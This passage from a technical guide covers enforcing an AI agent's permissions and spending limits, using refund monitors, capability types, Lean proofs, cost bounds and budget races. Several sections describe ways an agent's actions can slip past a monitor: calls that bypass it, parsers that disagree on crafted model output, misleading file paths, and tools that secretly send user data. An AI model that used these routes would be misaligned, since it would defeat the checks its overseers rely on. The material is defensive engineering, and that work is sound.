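    pub fn check(order: u64, cents: u64, facts: &Facts)
        -> Option<Approved> {
        if allowed(order, cents, facts) {
            Some(Approved { order, cents })
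        } else {
            None
        }
    }

    pub fn send(refund: Approved) {
        // contacts the payment company
    }
}
```

The fields of `Approved` are private, so code outside this module can't create an `Approved` value. `send` requires one, and only `check` creates one, after the policy has allowed the refund. Every call to `send` therefore follows a successful check. Because `send` uses up the value, the program can't use the same approval twice.

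However, if the program keeps the approved value for an hour, the manager may withdraw the permission in the meantime, and the type does not record that change. The access guarantee requires that the policy in force when the call is received allow it, so the program must either send the refund immediately or check it again.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to code that the agent writes. It uses *capabilities*, which *LACUNA* (2026) defines as unforgeable program values that each authorise a specific effect. For instance, code can write to a file only if it holds the capability for that file. The agent submits programs in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a capability it doesn't have. The compiler also tracks which values contain a capability, so a program can't save a capability and use it after the permission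 has ended.

To make this reliable, Odersky and colleagues forbid language features that could hide a capability from the compiler. They still have to trust the Scala compiler, the runtime and the library that carries out the effects. Some library modules are exempt from the restrictions because their programmers have vouched for them. This is a much larger trusted base than Anderson intended, though it is the same for every program the agent writes.

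### Finding every call in existing code

A shop that doesn't want to rewrite an older program around a new type can instead use *static analysis*, which examines code without running it. The analysis can list the places that call the payment library and flag any that lack a check.

It is difficult to find every call that can lead to an action. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) points out that agent frameworks can hide these calls behind wrappers, plugins, remote tools and functions that the program registers while it runs. If the analysis misses one, it may wrongly report complete mediation. No analysis can be exact for every program, but a cautious one can treat each call it can't resolve as one that might perform an action, such as issuing a refund. The developer then has to rewrite or justify each of those calls, and repeat the analysis whenever the code changes.

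### Sending exactly what the monitor checked

The access guarantee also requires the connector to receive the exact arguments that the monitor checked. Code that parses the model's message twice can violate this. Let m be the text of the model's tool call. The monitor parses m, which gives the values x = p(m), and checks x against the policy. Suppose the connector then parses the text again with different code, q. The check applies to the refund that goes out only if

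p(m) = q(m) for every text m that the model could produce.

This is hard to establish because two parsers may agree on all ordinary messages but differ on strange ones, which an attacker who influences the model can look for. The condition is unnecessary if the monitor passes x itself to the connector. The payment company still has to interpret the final request correctly, but the shop's own code writes that request in a fixed format.

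Reading a value twice can also let an unchecked value through if it changes between the reads. Suppose the monitor looks up the card for order 8812 and confirms that it belongs to the customer. If someone edits the record before the connector looks up the card again, the money goes to a card the monitor never checked. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies it in agents that operate web browsers, where a page can change after the agent has chosen a button but before the click takes effect.

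Silverlock's solution is for the program to build the complete request, including the operation, the recipient and every argument that affects its scope, then freeze it, check it and execute that same request. A cryptographic signature can substitute for this only if it covers the arguments. For example, under the standard that Silverlock uses to tie a credential to a key, the signature covers the type of request and its address but not its contents. If the shop sends all refund requests to one address, the signature doesn't distinguish a $60 refund from a $6,000 one.

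A name can also refer to something other than what its text suggests. Leong's monitor blocked 83 attempts to act outside the permitted scope, and 34 of them used a file path that looked permitted but led to a file elsewhere. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) converts each path to a standard form before comparing it with a permission. In the shop, the monitor can look up the payment company's identifier for the original payment, check that payment, and give the connector the identifier instead of the order number. The connector must not repeat the lookup. Son's guarantees for Governed MCP exclude a similar case, in which several agents run at once and a tool resolves a path after the gateway has checked it.

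### Tools that do more than they declare

Suppose the monitor approves a $60 refund and the refund tool pays it but also sends the customer's details to an analytics company. The monitor doesn't check that second action because it never appears as a tool call.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found mismatches in 9.93%, across 2,214 servers. They illustrate the problem with a weather tool that also stores the user's query and reports it to an analytics service. But the 9.93% overstates the risk of hidden actions, because the most common mismatch was a tool that did less than its description promised. The figure is also an estimate, because the researchers used a language model to judge whether each description matched its code.

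*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) combines code analysis with sandboxes to control such effects. The analysis traces which inputs of a tool can influence which effects. One example tool claims only to write a file but also reports usage statistics. Its summary shows that the path and the content both influence what the tool writes to disk, and that the content also influences what it sends over the network. The tool sends only the length of the content, but even that may be sensitive. Because the summary reveals the network access, the user's software can refuse the tool whenever the policy forbids such access.

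The summary can't show whether the tool obeys a rule such as "write only in the project folder", because the path isn't known until the call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that checks the path at run time. A second analysis confirms that every effect runs in a sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the sandbox settings. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the user also needs *remote attestation*, which is hardware-backed evidence that the server is running the analyzed code.

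Adam and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a harmless version and a version with an unwanted effect:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Unwanted effects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers supplied the correct policy each time. But the two partial methods failed for understandable reasons. The single sandbox applied one fixed policy to every task, and the analysis, used alone, had to reject any file write that might go to the wrong place.

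The prototype handles tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms for Python and JavaScript, whose flexibility makes them harder to analyse. The analysis also doesn't cover what happens inside outside services, and the sandboxes restrict network access only by domain. For the shop, a refund and a new charge would both go to the payment company's domain, so the monitor must still control the contents of the request.

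*Kairos* (2026) avoids relying on declarations by placing the monitor at the boundary of the agent's isolated environment, where every incoming and outgoing event passes through it. Even an undeclared upload from inside that environment would reach the monitor. However, the monitor can only approximate where the data in an event came from. A tool on a remote server can also act outside the boundary, so the server needs its own controls.

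### Mediation as a premise in Lean

A proof assistant can make the assumption about mediation explicit, but it can't inspect the shop's network. David and colleagues call their assumption the *Effect Observability Assumption*. They prove in Lean, by the induction described earlier, that the trace of events the monitor allows satisfies the rules. The theorem doesn't cover events that never reached the monitor.

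To apply the theorem to the shop, an engineer has to add a premise about the real system. A simplified version might be:

```lean
theorem real_refunds_allowed
    (mediated : real = run policy proposed) :
    Satisfies policy real := by
  rw [mediated]
  exact enforcement_soundness policy proposed
```

Here `real` is the trace of refunds that actually reach the payment company, and `run policy proposed` is the trace that the monitor allows. The premise `mediated` states that these two traces are the same. The proof replaces one with the other and then uses the theorem about the monitor. Lean checks this reasoning, but the evidence for `mediated` has to come from the credentials, the network rules and the code.

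David and colleagues divide the assumption into obligations for whoever deploys the system. Every real effect must correspond to an accurately described event, and that event must reach the monitor before the effect occurs. A refused effect must have no other way to occur. If the rules restrict where data may go, the event must also list every data flow the rules are meant to cover.

These obligations determine where the monitor can be placed. In an example from David and colleagues, an agent may read web pages but not submit data to them. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can observe the connection, but encryption hides the type of request, so the monitor for this rule must check the request before it is encrypted. The shop's monitor likewise needs the refund amount before the connector encrypts the request.

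The system may also change after the engineer has checked it. The Lean files include a simple model of a deployment with a flag that is true when mediation is in place. If the flag starts true and every change keeps it true, all later traces satisfy the rules. An engineer must still show that each real change, such as adding a tool, preserves mediation. For tools that an agent acquires while running, David and colleagues require a sandbox that lets those tools act only through the monitored interface.

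If one refund bypasses the monitor, `mediated` is false and the theorem no longer applies to the trace as a whole. Refunds that did pass through the monitor still went to the right customers, because that check applies to each refund separately. But the daily limit can fail, because it depends on the total of all refunds. If a script pays out $60 without going through the monitor, the monitor can still approve its full $500, and the shop pays out $560 even though every decision the monitor made was correct.

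## Bounding the cost of a call before it is made

The ledger described earlier keeps spending within the budget only if no call costs more than its reservation. Since the length of a model's answer isn't known in advance, the program needs an upper bound on the call's cost before it sends the request.

### The formula and an example

Providers let the caller set a maximum number of output tokens. The most that a call can cost is then

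R = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price.

The program can count or estimate the input tokens before the call. For the output, the formula uses the maximum length that the limit allows.

Suppose the shop's model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and a session has spent $1.90 of its $2 limit. The next call has 20,000 input tokens.

| Output limit | Input cost | Highest output cost | R | Spent + R | Decision |
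|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.12 | $2.02 | Refuse |
| 2,000 tokens | $0.06 | $0.03 | $0.09 | $1.99 | Allow |

With an answer of only 500 tokens, the refused call would have cost less than $0.07 and stayed within the budget.

The program can also set the output limit from the money that is left. After the input, $0.04 remains, which pays for 2,666 output tokens. TokenOps, a cost-control system that Microsoft described in 2026, has a policy that either lowers the output limit or halts the run when the worst-case cost of the next call exceeds the remaining budget. A lower limit keeps the bound valid, but the answer may break off halfway through a tool call, and the shop still pays for it. Once the conversation has grown past 33,333 tokens, it is better to refuse the call, because the input alone costs more than the remaining $0.10.

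### Sixty-three cases of overspending

*Token Budgets*, published by Khan in June 2026, includes a catalogue of budget failures in 21 open-source agent projects. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub and either offered a budget setting or had a public bug report with runaway cost in its title. Khan searched the projects' bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 reports from 2023 to April 2026. In 63 of them, a user had overspent. Most of the other 47 are requests for a budget feature or admissions by maintainers that theirs is missing or broken.

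Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Main cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| A loop that keeps retrying | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see or that the software misreported | 22 |
| A conversation that keeps growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spending at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

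These counts are rough. A second person sorted the same reports and agreed only moderately with the first sorting (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many cases fit more than one cause. For example, a retry loop kept going because the software had dropped the setting that limited retries.

One user lost about $2,150, the largest reported loss. Another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Maintainers often repaired such faults within a day or two of a report, but users had already lost money by then.

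The catalogue shows that overspending recurs in projects built by different teams. It can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose the projects partly for having such complaints and has no count of the runs that went well. Khan also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without any cost-related keywords and found candidate reports in 12 of them. But only one person classified those reports, and a project with one complaint counts the same as a project with fifty. Closed products such as the code editor Cursor are missing. Khan adds that nobody prevented any of the catalogued overruns before a user paid, but people have no reason to file a bug report about an overrun that was prevented.

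### Checking before a call and checking after it

Many of these projects had limits of some kind. So did the five set-ups that overspent in Khan's $0.02 retry-loop test, described earlier, but none of them checked the cost before a call:

| Set-up | What it limits | When it checks the cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | Steps or turns | Never | 30 of 30 each |
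| LangGraph with a cost callback | Dollars | After each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM proxy | Dollars | After each call | 30 of 30 |
| *Token Budgets* | Dollars | Before each call | 0 of 30 |

A limit on steps doesn't limit dollars, because one step can cost far more than another. In a second test, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a cap of $0.0054, CrewAI stayed within its limit of five iterations but spent almost 14 times the cap. The two set-ups that checked dollars after each call stopped one call too late, at 168% of the cap. That overshoot may be acceptable where a call costs a fraction of a cent. Microsoft raises a similar objection to monthly account caps, because they react to a total that is known only after the money is spent.

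Khan wrote the winning program in Rust and used the language's ownership rules to protect the budget, but those rules don't explain why it had no overruns. A four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates also had none in 30 runs. A Python version that checked at the same point but used rougher estimates exceeded the $0.0054 cap by 68% on Claude and 53% on Llama. So a check before the call helps only if the cost estimate is high enough.

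The 30 runs were near-identical repeats, so a further 160 runs at various levels of randomness are better evidence, and none of them went over budget. One of the zero-overrun results is weaker evidence than it looks, because with the $0.0054 cap on Claude Haiku 4.5, the Rust program refused the first call and spent nothing. In a similar run without a cap, the model stopped by itself after spending $0.0036, which is less than the cap.

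### A theorem with five premises

Khan proves the bound for an abstract version of the program and leaves open whether the compiled program matches it. Let cᵢ be the provider's charge for call i, rᵢ the program's reservation for it, and B the budget. The theorem states that

Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ ≤ B

throughout the session, as long as five premises hold:

| Premise | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
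| Sound token estimate | The estimate is at least the number of input tokens that the provider bills | The provider adds text of its own to the request |
| No overflow | Every budget is below 2⁶³ units, so the sum of two budgets still fits in the computer's 64-bit number | A conversion error turns a negative amount into an enormous positive one |
| Output cap respected | The provider bills no more output tokens than the caller's limit | The provider bills for tokens that the limit doesn't cover |
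| Truthful usage reports | The cost reported after the call is at least the cost billed | A software library leaves some tokens out of the report |
| Stable prices | The provider charges the prices that the program used for its reservation | The program switches to a more expensive model |

The proof is short. Suppose the provider bills t input tokens at price p and u output tokens at price q. The program estimated E input tokens and set an output limit of M. Then

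c = p·t + q·u ≤ p·E + q·M = r,

because t ≤ E, u ≤ M and the prices are the same on both sides. Adding up all the calls gives Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ. The program never reserves more than it has left, so Σ rᵢ ≤ B.

That last step is correct only if the program never returns unused money to the budget. Suppose the budget B is $0.10, and two calls each reserve $0.09 and cost $0.01. The program returns $0.08 after the first call, which makes room for the second. The reservations add up to $0.18, which is more than B, although the charges total only $0.02. Subtracting each refund from its reservation before adding up the reservations repairs the argument. If the usage reports are accurate, what remains of each reservation still covers the charge, so Σ cᵢ ≤ B.

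A program needs truthful reports only for these refunds. If it counts every reservation as fully spent, it doesn't need the reports, but it runs out of budget much sooner.

The theorem also relies on the amounts being in the right unit. Khan's program counts in units of $0.00001, labeled micro-cents, but a real micro-cent is a thousand times smaller. A developer who converted a $2 limit into real micro-cents would set a limit of $2,000, and the theorem would hold for that limit. One of Khan's own code examples sets aside 10,000 units, which is $0.10, but the comment gives the amount as $0.01.

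### How much to reserve

A program can safely estimate the number of tokens in a text input by counting its bytes, since a token of ordinary text covers at least one byte. The estimate is high because a token of English averages about four characters. For Claude models, Khan doubles the estimate because the provider adds text of its own, for example around tool descriptions. In the worst case Khan observed, the true count was 1.88 times the original estimate. Doubling leaves a margin of about 6% over that case, so a request only slightly worse than the ones Khan tried could exceed the doubled estimate.

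*Token Budgets* compares three ways of estimating:

| Method | Reservation as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte count with a fixed margin (the default) | 2.5 (median), 6.2 (mean) | Negligible |
| Byte count with an adaptive margin | 2.1 (median) | Negligible |
| Exact count by the model's tokenizer | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

According to Khan, the default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. The adaptive method reserves less, and its reservation covered the actual cost for all 100 test prompts. At 95% confidence, however, that result still allows a failure rate of up to 3%, so a proof cannot assume that the reservation is always enough.

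Counting the input tokens exactly still leaves the length of the output uncertain. If the shop's call has exactly 20,000 input tokens and an output limit of 4,000, the program reserves $0.12. An answer of 500 tokens brings the real cost to $0.0675, so the reservation is about 1.8 times the real cost. The two amounts are close only when answers nearly fill their limit or contribute little to the cost.

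If an agent makes five calls to answer one message, exact counts would add roughly five to nine seconds to the customer's wait. The shop can avoid most of that delay by starting with the byte count, which gives a higher estimate of the cost. If that estimate fits the budget, the exact one would too, so the program needs the exact count only when the byte count would lead to a refusal.

The program returns the unused part of a reservation after each call, so a high reservation doesn't increase the charge. In a session that makes one call at a time, the loss comes at the end, when the next reservation no longer fits and the remaining money goes unspent. Khan ran 40 small tasks on Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust, with a cap of $0.05. The program served 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent $0.0404. By the program's own estimates, a typical task cost about $0.002 but needed a reservation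 of about $0.01, slightly more than the $0.0096 that was left. At that typical cost, about five more tasks would have fit.

Some companies also pay providers in advance, so their reservations tie up cash. Khan calculates that 1,000 sessions a day, averaging $0.50 each, would commit $3,000 a day under the default method.

### Does the output limit cover hidden reasoning?

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for the reasoning tokens even if the caller never receives them. Khan excludes such models from the theorem, arguing that the caller's output limit doesn't bound their hidden reasoning. If that were true, the formula would fail for most of the models a shop might want to use.

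The providers' documentation contradicts Khan on this point. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, `max_tokens` is a strict limit on reasoning and answer tokens combined. Anthropic's *extended thinking models* described the same rule for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, more than a year before Khan's study. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes `max_output_tokens` as a limit on reasoning and final output combined. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* calls `max_tokens` a hard limit on both for Claude models on Amazon's service.

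For Google's Gemini models, the evidence comes from developers. *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a post by NeonByteNomad, records a call that stopped at its output limit after 65,535 reasoning tokens, without an answer. Reasoning tokens also count toward the limit according to a forum reply to Tomasz_Swiercz in *Gemini 2.5 pro*. The formula therefore seems to hold for all three companies' reasoning models, provided that the program sets the limit and reserves enough to cover all of it. This evidence does not settle whether the formula holds for DeepSeek-R1, which Khan also excludes.

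A change at OpenAI may explain the confusion. OpenAI's Atty explained in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?* that `max_tokens` had stood for both the number of tokens OpenAI billed and the number the caller received. Hidden reasoning made the billed number larger, so OpenAI introduced `max_completion_tokens`, which bounds the bill but doesn't predict how much text the caller will get.

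For reasoning models, Khan recommends other controls, OpenAI's effort level and Anthropic's `budget_tokens`, and describes both as caps that the provider enforces. The documentation contradicts this too. Anthropic calls its own effort setting soft guidance, and *Extended thinking* describes `budget_tokens` as a target that the model may miss. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject `budget_tokens` with an error. Google warns that Gemini may also exceed its thinking budget.

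User reports show that models can depart far from these settings. In *thinkingLevel*, from June 2026, a developer sent Gemini a 42-token prompt at the "low" setting with web search on. The model produced 63,853 reasoning tokens and no answer. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost $0.96, nearly half of the shop's session budget. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, another developer set the effort to none and the output limit to 100. The model reasoned anyway, but the output limit stopped it at exactly 100 tokens.

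With reasoning models, the bound still holds but requires setting aside more of the budget for each call. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when developers first try these models. At $15 per million tokens, that is $0.375, so the shop's program would have to start refusing calls with more than a sixth of the $2 still unspent. With the 2,000-token limit from the first example, the model might use every token on reasoning, and the shop would pay $0.09 for no reply.

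Estimating a call's cost from past calls is risky. AWS points out that an application that moves from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5 without changing its requests will start to incur charges for reasoning, because the newer model reasons by default. A reservation for the full output limit, unlike one based on last month's average answer, already covers this cost.

### Photos, files and earlier reasoning

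Suppose the customer attaches a photo of the cracked kettle. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, Gemini counts a small image as 258 tokens and divides a larger one into tiles of 258 tokens each. A photo with four tiles comes to 1,032 tokens, or about $0.003 at $3 per million. But a 2-megabyte photo encoded as text inside the request takes up about 2.7 million characters. If the program uses the byte count as its bound on tokens, it reserves $8 and refuses a call that it could easily afford.

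Reserving too little for a call breaks the guarantee. This can happen when a program uploads a file first and then sends only its address, which takes a few dozen bytes. A one-hour video can come to about 1.08 million tokens, or $3.24, but a reservation based on the byte count would be almost zero. Google's counting service returns the number of input tokens for text, images and video before the call. That isn't enough for a newer mode in which the model selects which parts of a video to load. The same video might then use only 108,000 tokens, but the number depends on the question, and the program receives it only after the call. A hard limit has to exclude this mode unless the provider promises a maximum.

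Providers can also bill reasoning from earlier turns as input. On recent Claude models, this reasoning stays in the conversation, and Anthropic bills it again. The program may have received only an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, so a count of the visible text is too low. Anthropic recommends its own counting service for such conversations. According to Google, Gemini's encrypted records of earlier reasoning also add to the billed input.

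### Discounts, fees and changes of model

Providers can cache the opening part of a conversation and charge less for reading it again. Khan gives Anthropic's price for cached input as a tenth of the normal price. The program should ignore this discount when it makes a reservation, because the cached copy may no longer be usable. In an example from Anthropic, the second request of a conversation reads 1,370 tokens from the cache. The caller changes the thinking budget before the third request, so the provider has to process and store those tokens again. The third request has 2,117 input tokens in all, but a reservation calculated with the discount would have covered only 884 at the normal price. If a provider charges extra for storing text, the reservation must include that surcharge too.

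Tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search, can add two further costs, a fee for each use and the tokens of the results that the model then reads. The bound becomes

R = input cost + highest output cost + maximum tool uses × (fee + maximum result tokens × input price).

Suppose a search costs $0.01 and returns up to 5,000 tokens, and the program allows five searches. The searches could add $0.05 in fees and $0.075 in input, raising the cost of the earlier call from $0.09 to $0.215. If the provider offers no limit on the number of searches or the length of their results, the formula has no finite value, and the program must leave the tool off.

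Changing models can also invalidate a reservation. Many programs fall back to a second model when the first is unavailable. If the shop reserves $0.12 at $3 and $15 per million tokens but the request goes to a model that costs $8 and $40, the same call can cost $0.32. The second model may also divide the same text into more tokens. The program therefore has to recalculate the reservation for the model that will receive the request.

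### When the usage report is too low

The usage report that follows a call can omit tokens even when no one intends to deceive. Google reports Gemini's tokens under several headings. According to *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, part of the documentation for the Java library LangChain4j, the ordinary output count excludes reasoning tokens, and the ordinary input count excludes tokens from tool results. A ledger that reads only those two counts records too few tokens. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a developer describes an outdated Google library that left reasoning tokens out of its reports. The bill was about 50 times what the developer expected.

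A low report does its damage through the refund. Suppose a call reserves $0.12 and costs $0.10, but the report shows $0.02. The program returns $0.10 to the budget, although $0.08 of that has already gone to the provider, and later calls spend it again. Khan simulated this with cost records from 1,000 real calls and a budget of $0.02 per session:

| Share of the real cost in the report | Sessions over budget | Average overspend |
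|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| One half | 666 of 1,000 | 14% |
| One fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 138% |
| One tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354% |

The ledger's invariant held in all of these sessions because the ledger contained only the reported costs. The program can refuse to issue a refund when a report is missing or lacks an expected field. It needs to do the same when an answer is cancelled, since the final report may never arrive. Never issuing refunds removes the dependence on reports, but at the default margin of four to six times the actual cost, a $2 session would end after 33 to 50 cents of actual spending.

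## Keeping the budget correct under concurrency, delegation and crashes

Even with a correct upper bound on every call, a program can overspend if two calls reserve the same money. The proof about the ledger assumed that each operation finishes before the next begins and that the ledger is never lost. Neither assumption holds automatically in real programs, which serve several customers at once, hand work to sub-agents and sometimes crash.

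### Two requests for the last $70

Suppose the shop has refunded $430 of its $500 daily limit when Ana and Ben each request $60. The program checks the total in one step and pays in another, as it did with the two $100 refunds described earlier.

| Step | Ana's request | Ben's request | Paid out so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $430, finds $70 left | | $430 |
| 2 | | Reads $430, finds $70 left | $430 |
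| 3 | Pays $60 | | $490 |
| 4 | | Pays $60 | $550 |

The ledger may not show the overspend. If each request writes back the total it calculated earlier ($430 + $60), then step 4 records $490 a second time. The shop has paid out $550, but its records show $10 still available.

Programmers call this a *race*. The gap between a database read and a database write may last a millisecond, but it lasts several seconds in a program that checks its budget, waits for a model's answer and only then records the cost. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives an enforcement algorithm that checks the policy against the budget counters, runs the tool and then updates the counters, which is safe only if calls never overlap.

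A model checker can find the fault from a short description of the system. The TLA+ language describes a system by its variables and the steps that can change them. A prime marks a variable's value after a step.

```
EXTENDS Integers
VARIABLES total, seen, stage

Init == /\ total = 430
        /\ seen  = [r \in {"Ana", "Ben"} |-> 0]
        /\ stage = [r \in {"Ana", "Ben"} |-> "read"]

Read(r) == /\ stage[r] = "read"
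           /\ seen'  = [seen EXCEPT ![r] = total]
           /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![r] = "pay"]
           /\ UNCHANGED total

Pay(r) == /\ stage[r] = "pay"
          /\ total' = IF seen[r] + 60 <= 500 THEN total + 60 ELSE total
          /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
          /\ UNCHANGED seen

Next == \E r \in {"Ana", "Ben"} : Read(r) \/ Pay(r)

WithinLimit == total <= 500
```

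TLC, the model checker for TLA+, starts at `Init`, tries every possible next step and tests `WithinLimit` in each new state. This description has 13 reachable states. The total is $550 in one of them, and TLC prints four steps that lead there, such as those in the table.

To remove the race, the program has to compare and reserve in one indivisible step:

```
Reserve(r) == /\ stage[r] = "read"
              /\ total' = IF total + 60 <= 500 THEN total + 60 ELSE total
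              /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
              /\ UNCHANGED seen
```

Here `total` includes reserved money. Replacing `Read` and `Pay` with `Reserve` leaves only four reachable states, and the highest total is $490. One customer gets the refund and the program refuses the other. TLC has checked this for two requests of $60, while the inductive proof covers any number of requests for any amounts.

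In a database, a single statement can do the work of `Reserve`:

```sql
UPDATE ledger
SET held = held + 60
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE AND spent + held + 60 <= 500;
```

The database locks the row while it compares and updates, then returns the number of rows it changed. The program may pay if one row changed and must refuse if none did. A lock inside the program also works if it covers both the comparison and the update. The program should release the lock before it makes the slow outside call, or each customer will have to wait for the previous customer's call to finish.

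### A budget that code can use only once

Programmers can easily introduce the race by accident when they use sub-agents. If the budget is an ordinary number, each sub-agent can hold its own copy, and spending from one copy doesn't reduce the others.

The Rust type in *Token Budgets* rules out such copies, because code can use each budget at most once. `spend` takes a budget and returns what is left. `split` takes a budget and returns two smaller ones, and `merge` joins two into one. In each case the old value is gone. In outline, with amounts in units of $0.00001:

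```rust
let (parent, child) = session.split(50_000)?;  // $0.50 for a sub-agent
tokio::spawn(look_up_order(child));            // hand it over

session.spend(10_000)?;   // error: `split` used this budget up
child.spend(10_000)?;     // error: the sub-agent owns it now
parent.clone();           // error: budgets have no copy operation
```

The compiler rejects each of the last three lines. When the sub-agent finishes, it can return its unspent money for the parent to merge into its own budget. If the sub-agent fails and its budget disappears, the session loses up to $0.50 of its allowance but can't overspend. Khan decided against a stricter kind of type that would force the program to account for every budget, because dropping one is often reasonable in error-handling code.

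The type prevents code from copying an existing budget, but a program could still create a new one, so Khan lets only code on a short, reviewable list call the function that creates budgets. A third-party library could also forge a budget by using Rust's "unsafe" features, which bypass the compiler's checks.

Khan tested the type on a race between three sub-agents, each attempting one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call cost 23 units in four of the five versions. The versions that reserved money set aside 31 units per call.

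| Version | Cap | Calls made | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |

In the unguarded version, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 3 × 23 = 69 units. The other four versions never overspent. As in Khan's retry-loop test, the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical.

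The two rows for the split budget are weak evidence for the type. With a cap of 60, each sub-agent got 20 units, too little for a reservation of 31, so the program made no calls. With a cap of 100, even the unguarded version would have stayed within the limit. The better evidence is that Khan translated the faulty Python program into Rust in three ways, and none compiled.

A Python programmer who remembers to use the lock gets the same bound on spending. The Rust type protects against forgetting the lock, but it doesn't affect whether the 31 units were enough. It also can't help most existing agents, since none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

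The two approaches also work together. In a trial with the Rig framework, four sub-agents shared a $0.05 pool, with each reservation a single-use value, and spent $0.0400 in total. Access to the pool was first come, first served, so one sub-agent made 11 calls and another made only 2.

### Saving the reservation before the call

A Rust budget exists only in the running program's memory. If the shop's program crashes and then gives the same session a new $2 budget, the session can spend its allowance twice. The program therefore has to keep the ledger in storage that survives a crash, and write to it before acting. Suppose the day's total is $430, and the program pays Ana $60 but crashes before recording it. After the restart the ledger still shows $430, so the program can approve another $70, bringing the day's actual total to $560.

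Agent libOS, Zhang's runtime for agents, handles each outside call in three phases. It first *prepares* the call by saving the reservation and a description of the intended action in one database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. It then *dispatches* the call and finally *settles* it. The payment company isn't part of the database, so no transaction can cover the payment as well. After a crash, the program has to decide what to do from the records it finds:

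| When the program crashed | What it finds | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saved the reservation | Nothing | Start again, since no call went out |
| After saving, before sending | A reservation that it never began to send | Release the reservation |
| After it may have begun to send | A reservation with no result | Keep the charge and look for a receipt |
| After it saved the result | A settled charge | Nothing more |

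To distinguish the second case from the third, the program needs another saved record. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) marks a call as uncertain before sending it or in the same step. If the program crashes after saving the mark but before sending the call, it will treat the call as possibly sent, and the shop may lose the use of $60 for the day. If the program instead saved the mark after sending, a crash in between could lead it to release money it has already paid.

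During recovery, Agent libOS establishes what it can about interrupted calls before it clears old reservations. If it cleared the reservations first, it could free money reserved for a payment that had already gone through.

Zhang's tests crashed the program at each of six points in the protocol, while a separate ledger recorded what the simulated provider actually did. In every case, the provider received the call at most once. Agent libOS budgets count resources such as calls, tokens and bytes, so the shop would have to add dollar amounts itself.

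### When a call's outcome is unknown

Zhu and Wang show that a program cannot safely release a reservation just because a reply hasn't arrived within some fixed time, however long. Suppose the program sends a refund at time t and has no reply by t + Δ. Either the refund never happened, or it happened and the reply is still on its way. The program cannot tell these cases apart, so any rule it follows must treat them alike, and releasing the reservation is wrong in the second case. A longer wait makes the second case rarer but doesn't rule it out.

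A budget split between sub-agents has the same weakness. In Zhu and Wang's example, two sub-agents are each allowed one payment. The second sub-agent makes its payment, while the first sends a payment but the reply is lost. The controlling program takes back the first sub-agent's allowance and gives it to the second, which pays again. The first sub-agent's payment then completes, so three payments go out even though the allowances never total more than two.

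If the payment company answers "no such refund" at 14:05, the request may still be stuck in the network and arrive at 14:06. Before a program releases money for a call that it may have sent, Zhu and Wang require the receiver to confirm that it never accepted the request and to block it from then on. Blocking alone isn't enough, because a refund that the company accepted earlier can still go through.

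Without such proof, the program has to charge the full reservation, like the small budget machine described earlier. Agent libOS does the same if it has no better measurement. For a refund, the full reservation is exactly the $60. For a model call with $0.12 reserved, the program charges $0.12 even if the answer cost only $0.07.

This caution can permanently use up money that nobody spent. Zhu and Wang keep the loss visible by sorting every dollar into one of six groups:

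available + in transit + reserved + unknown + spent + forfeited = budget.

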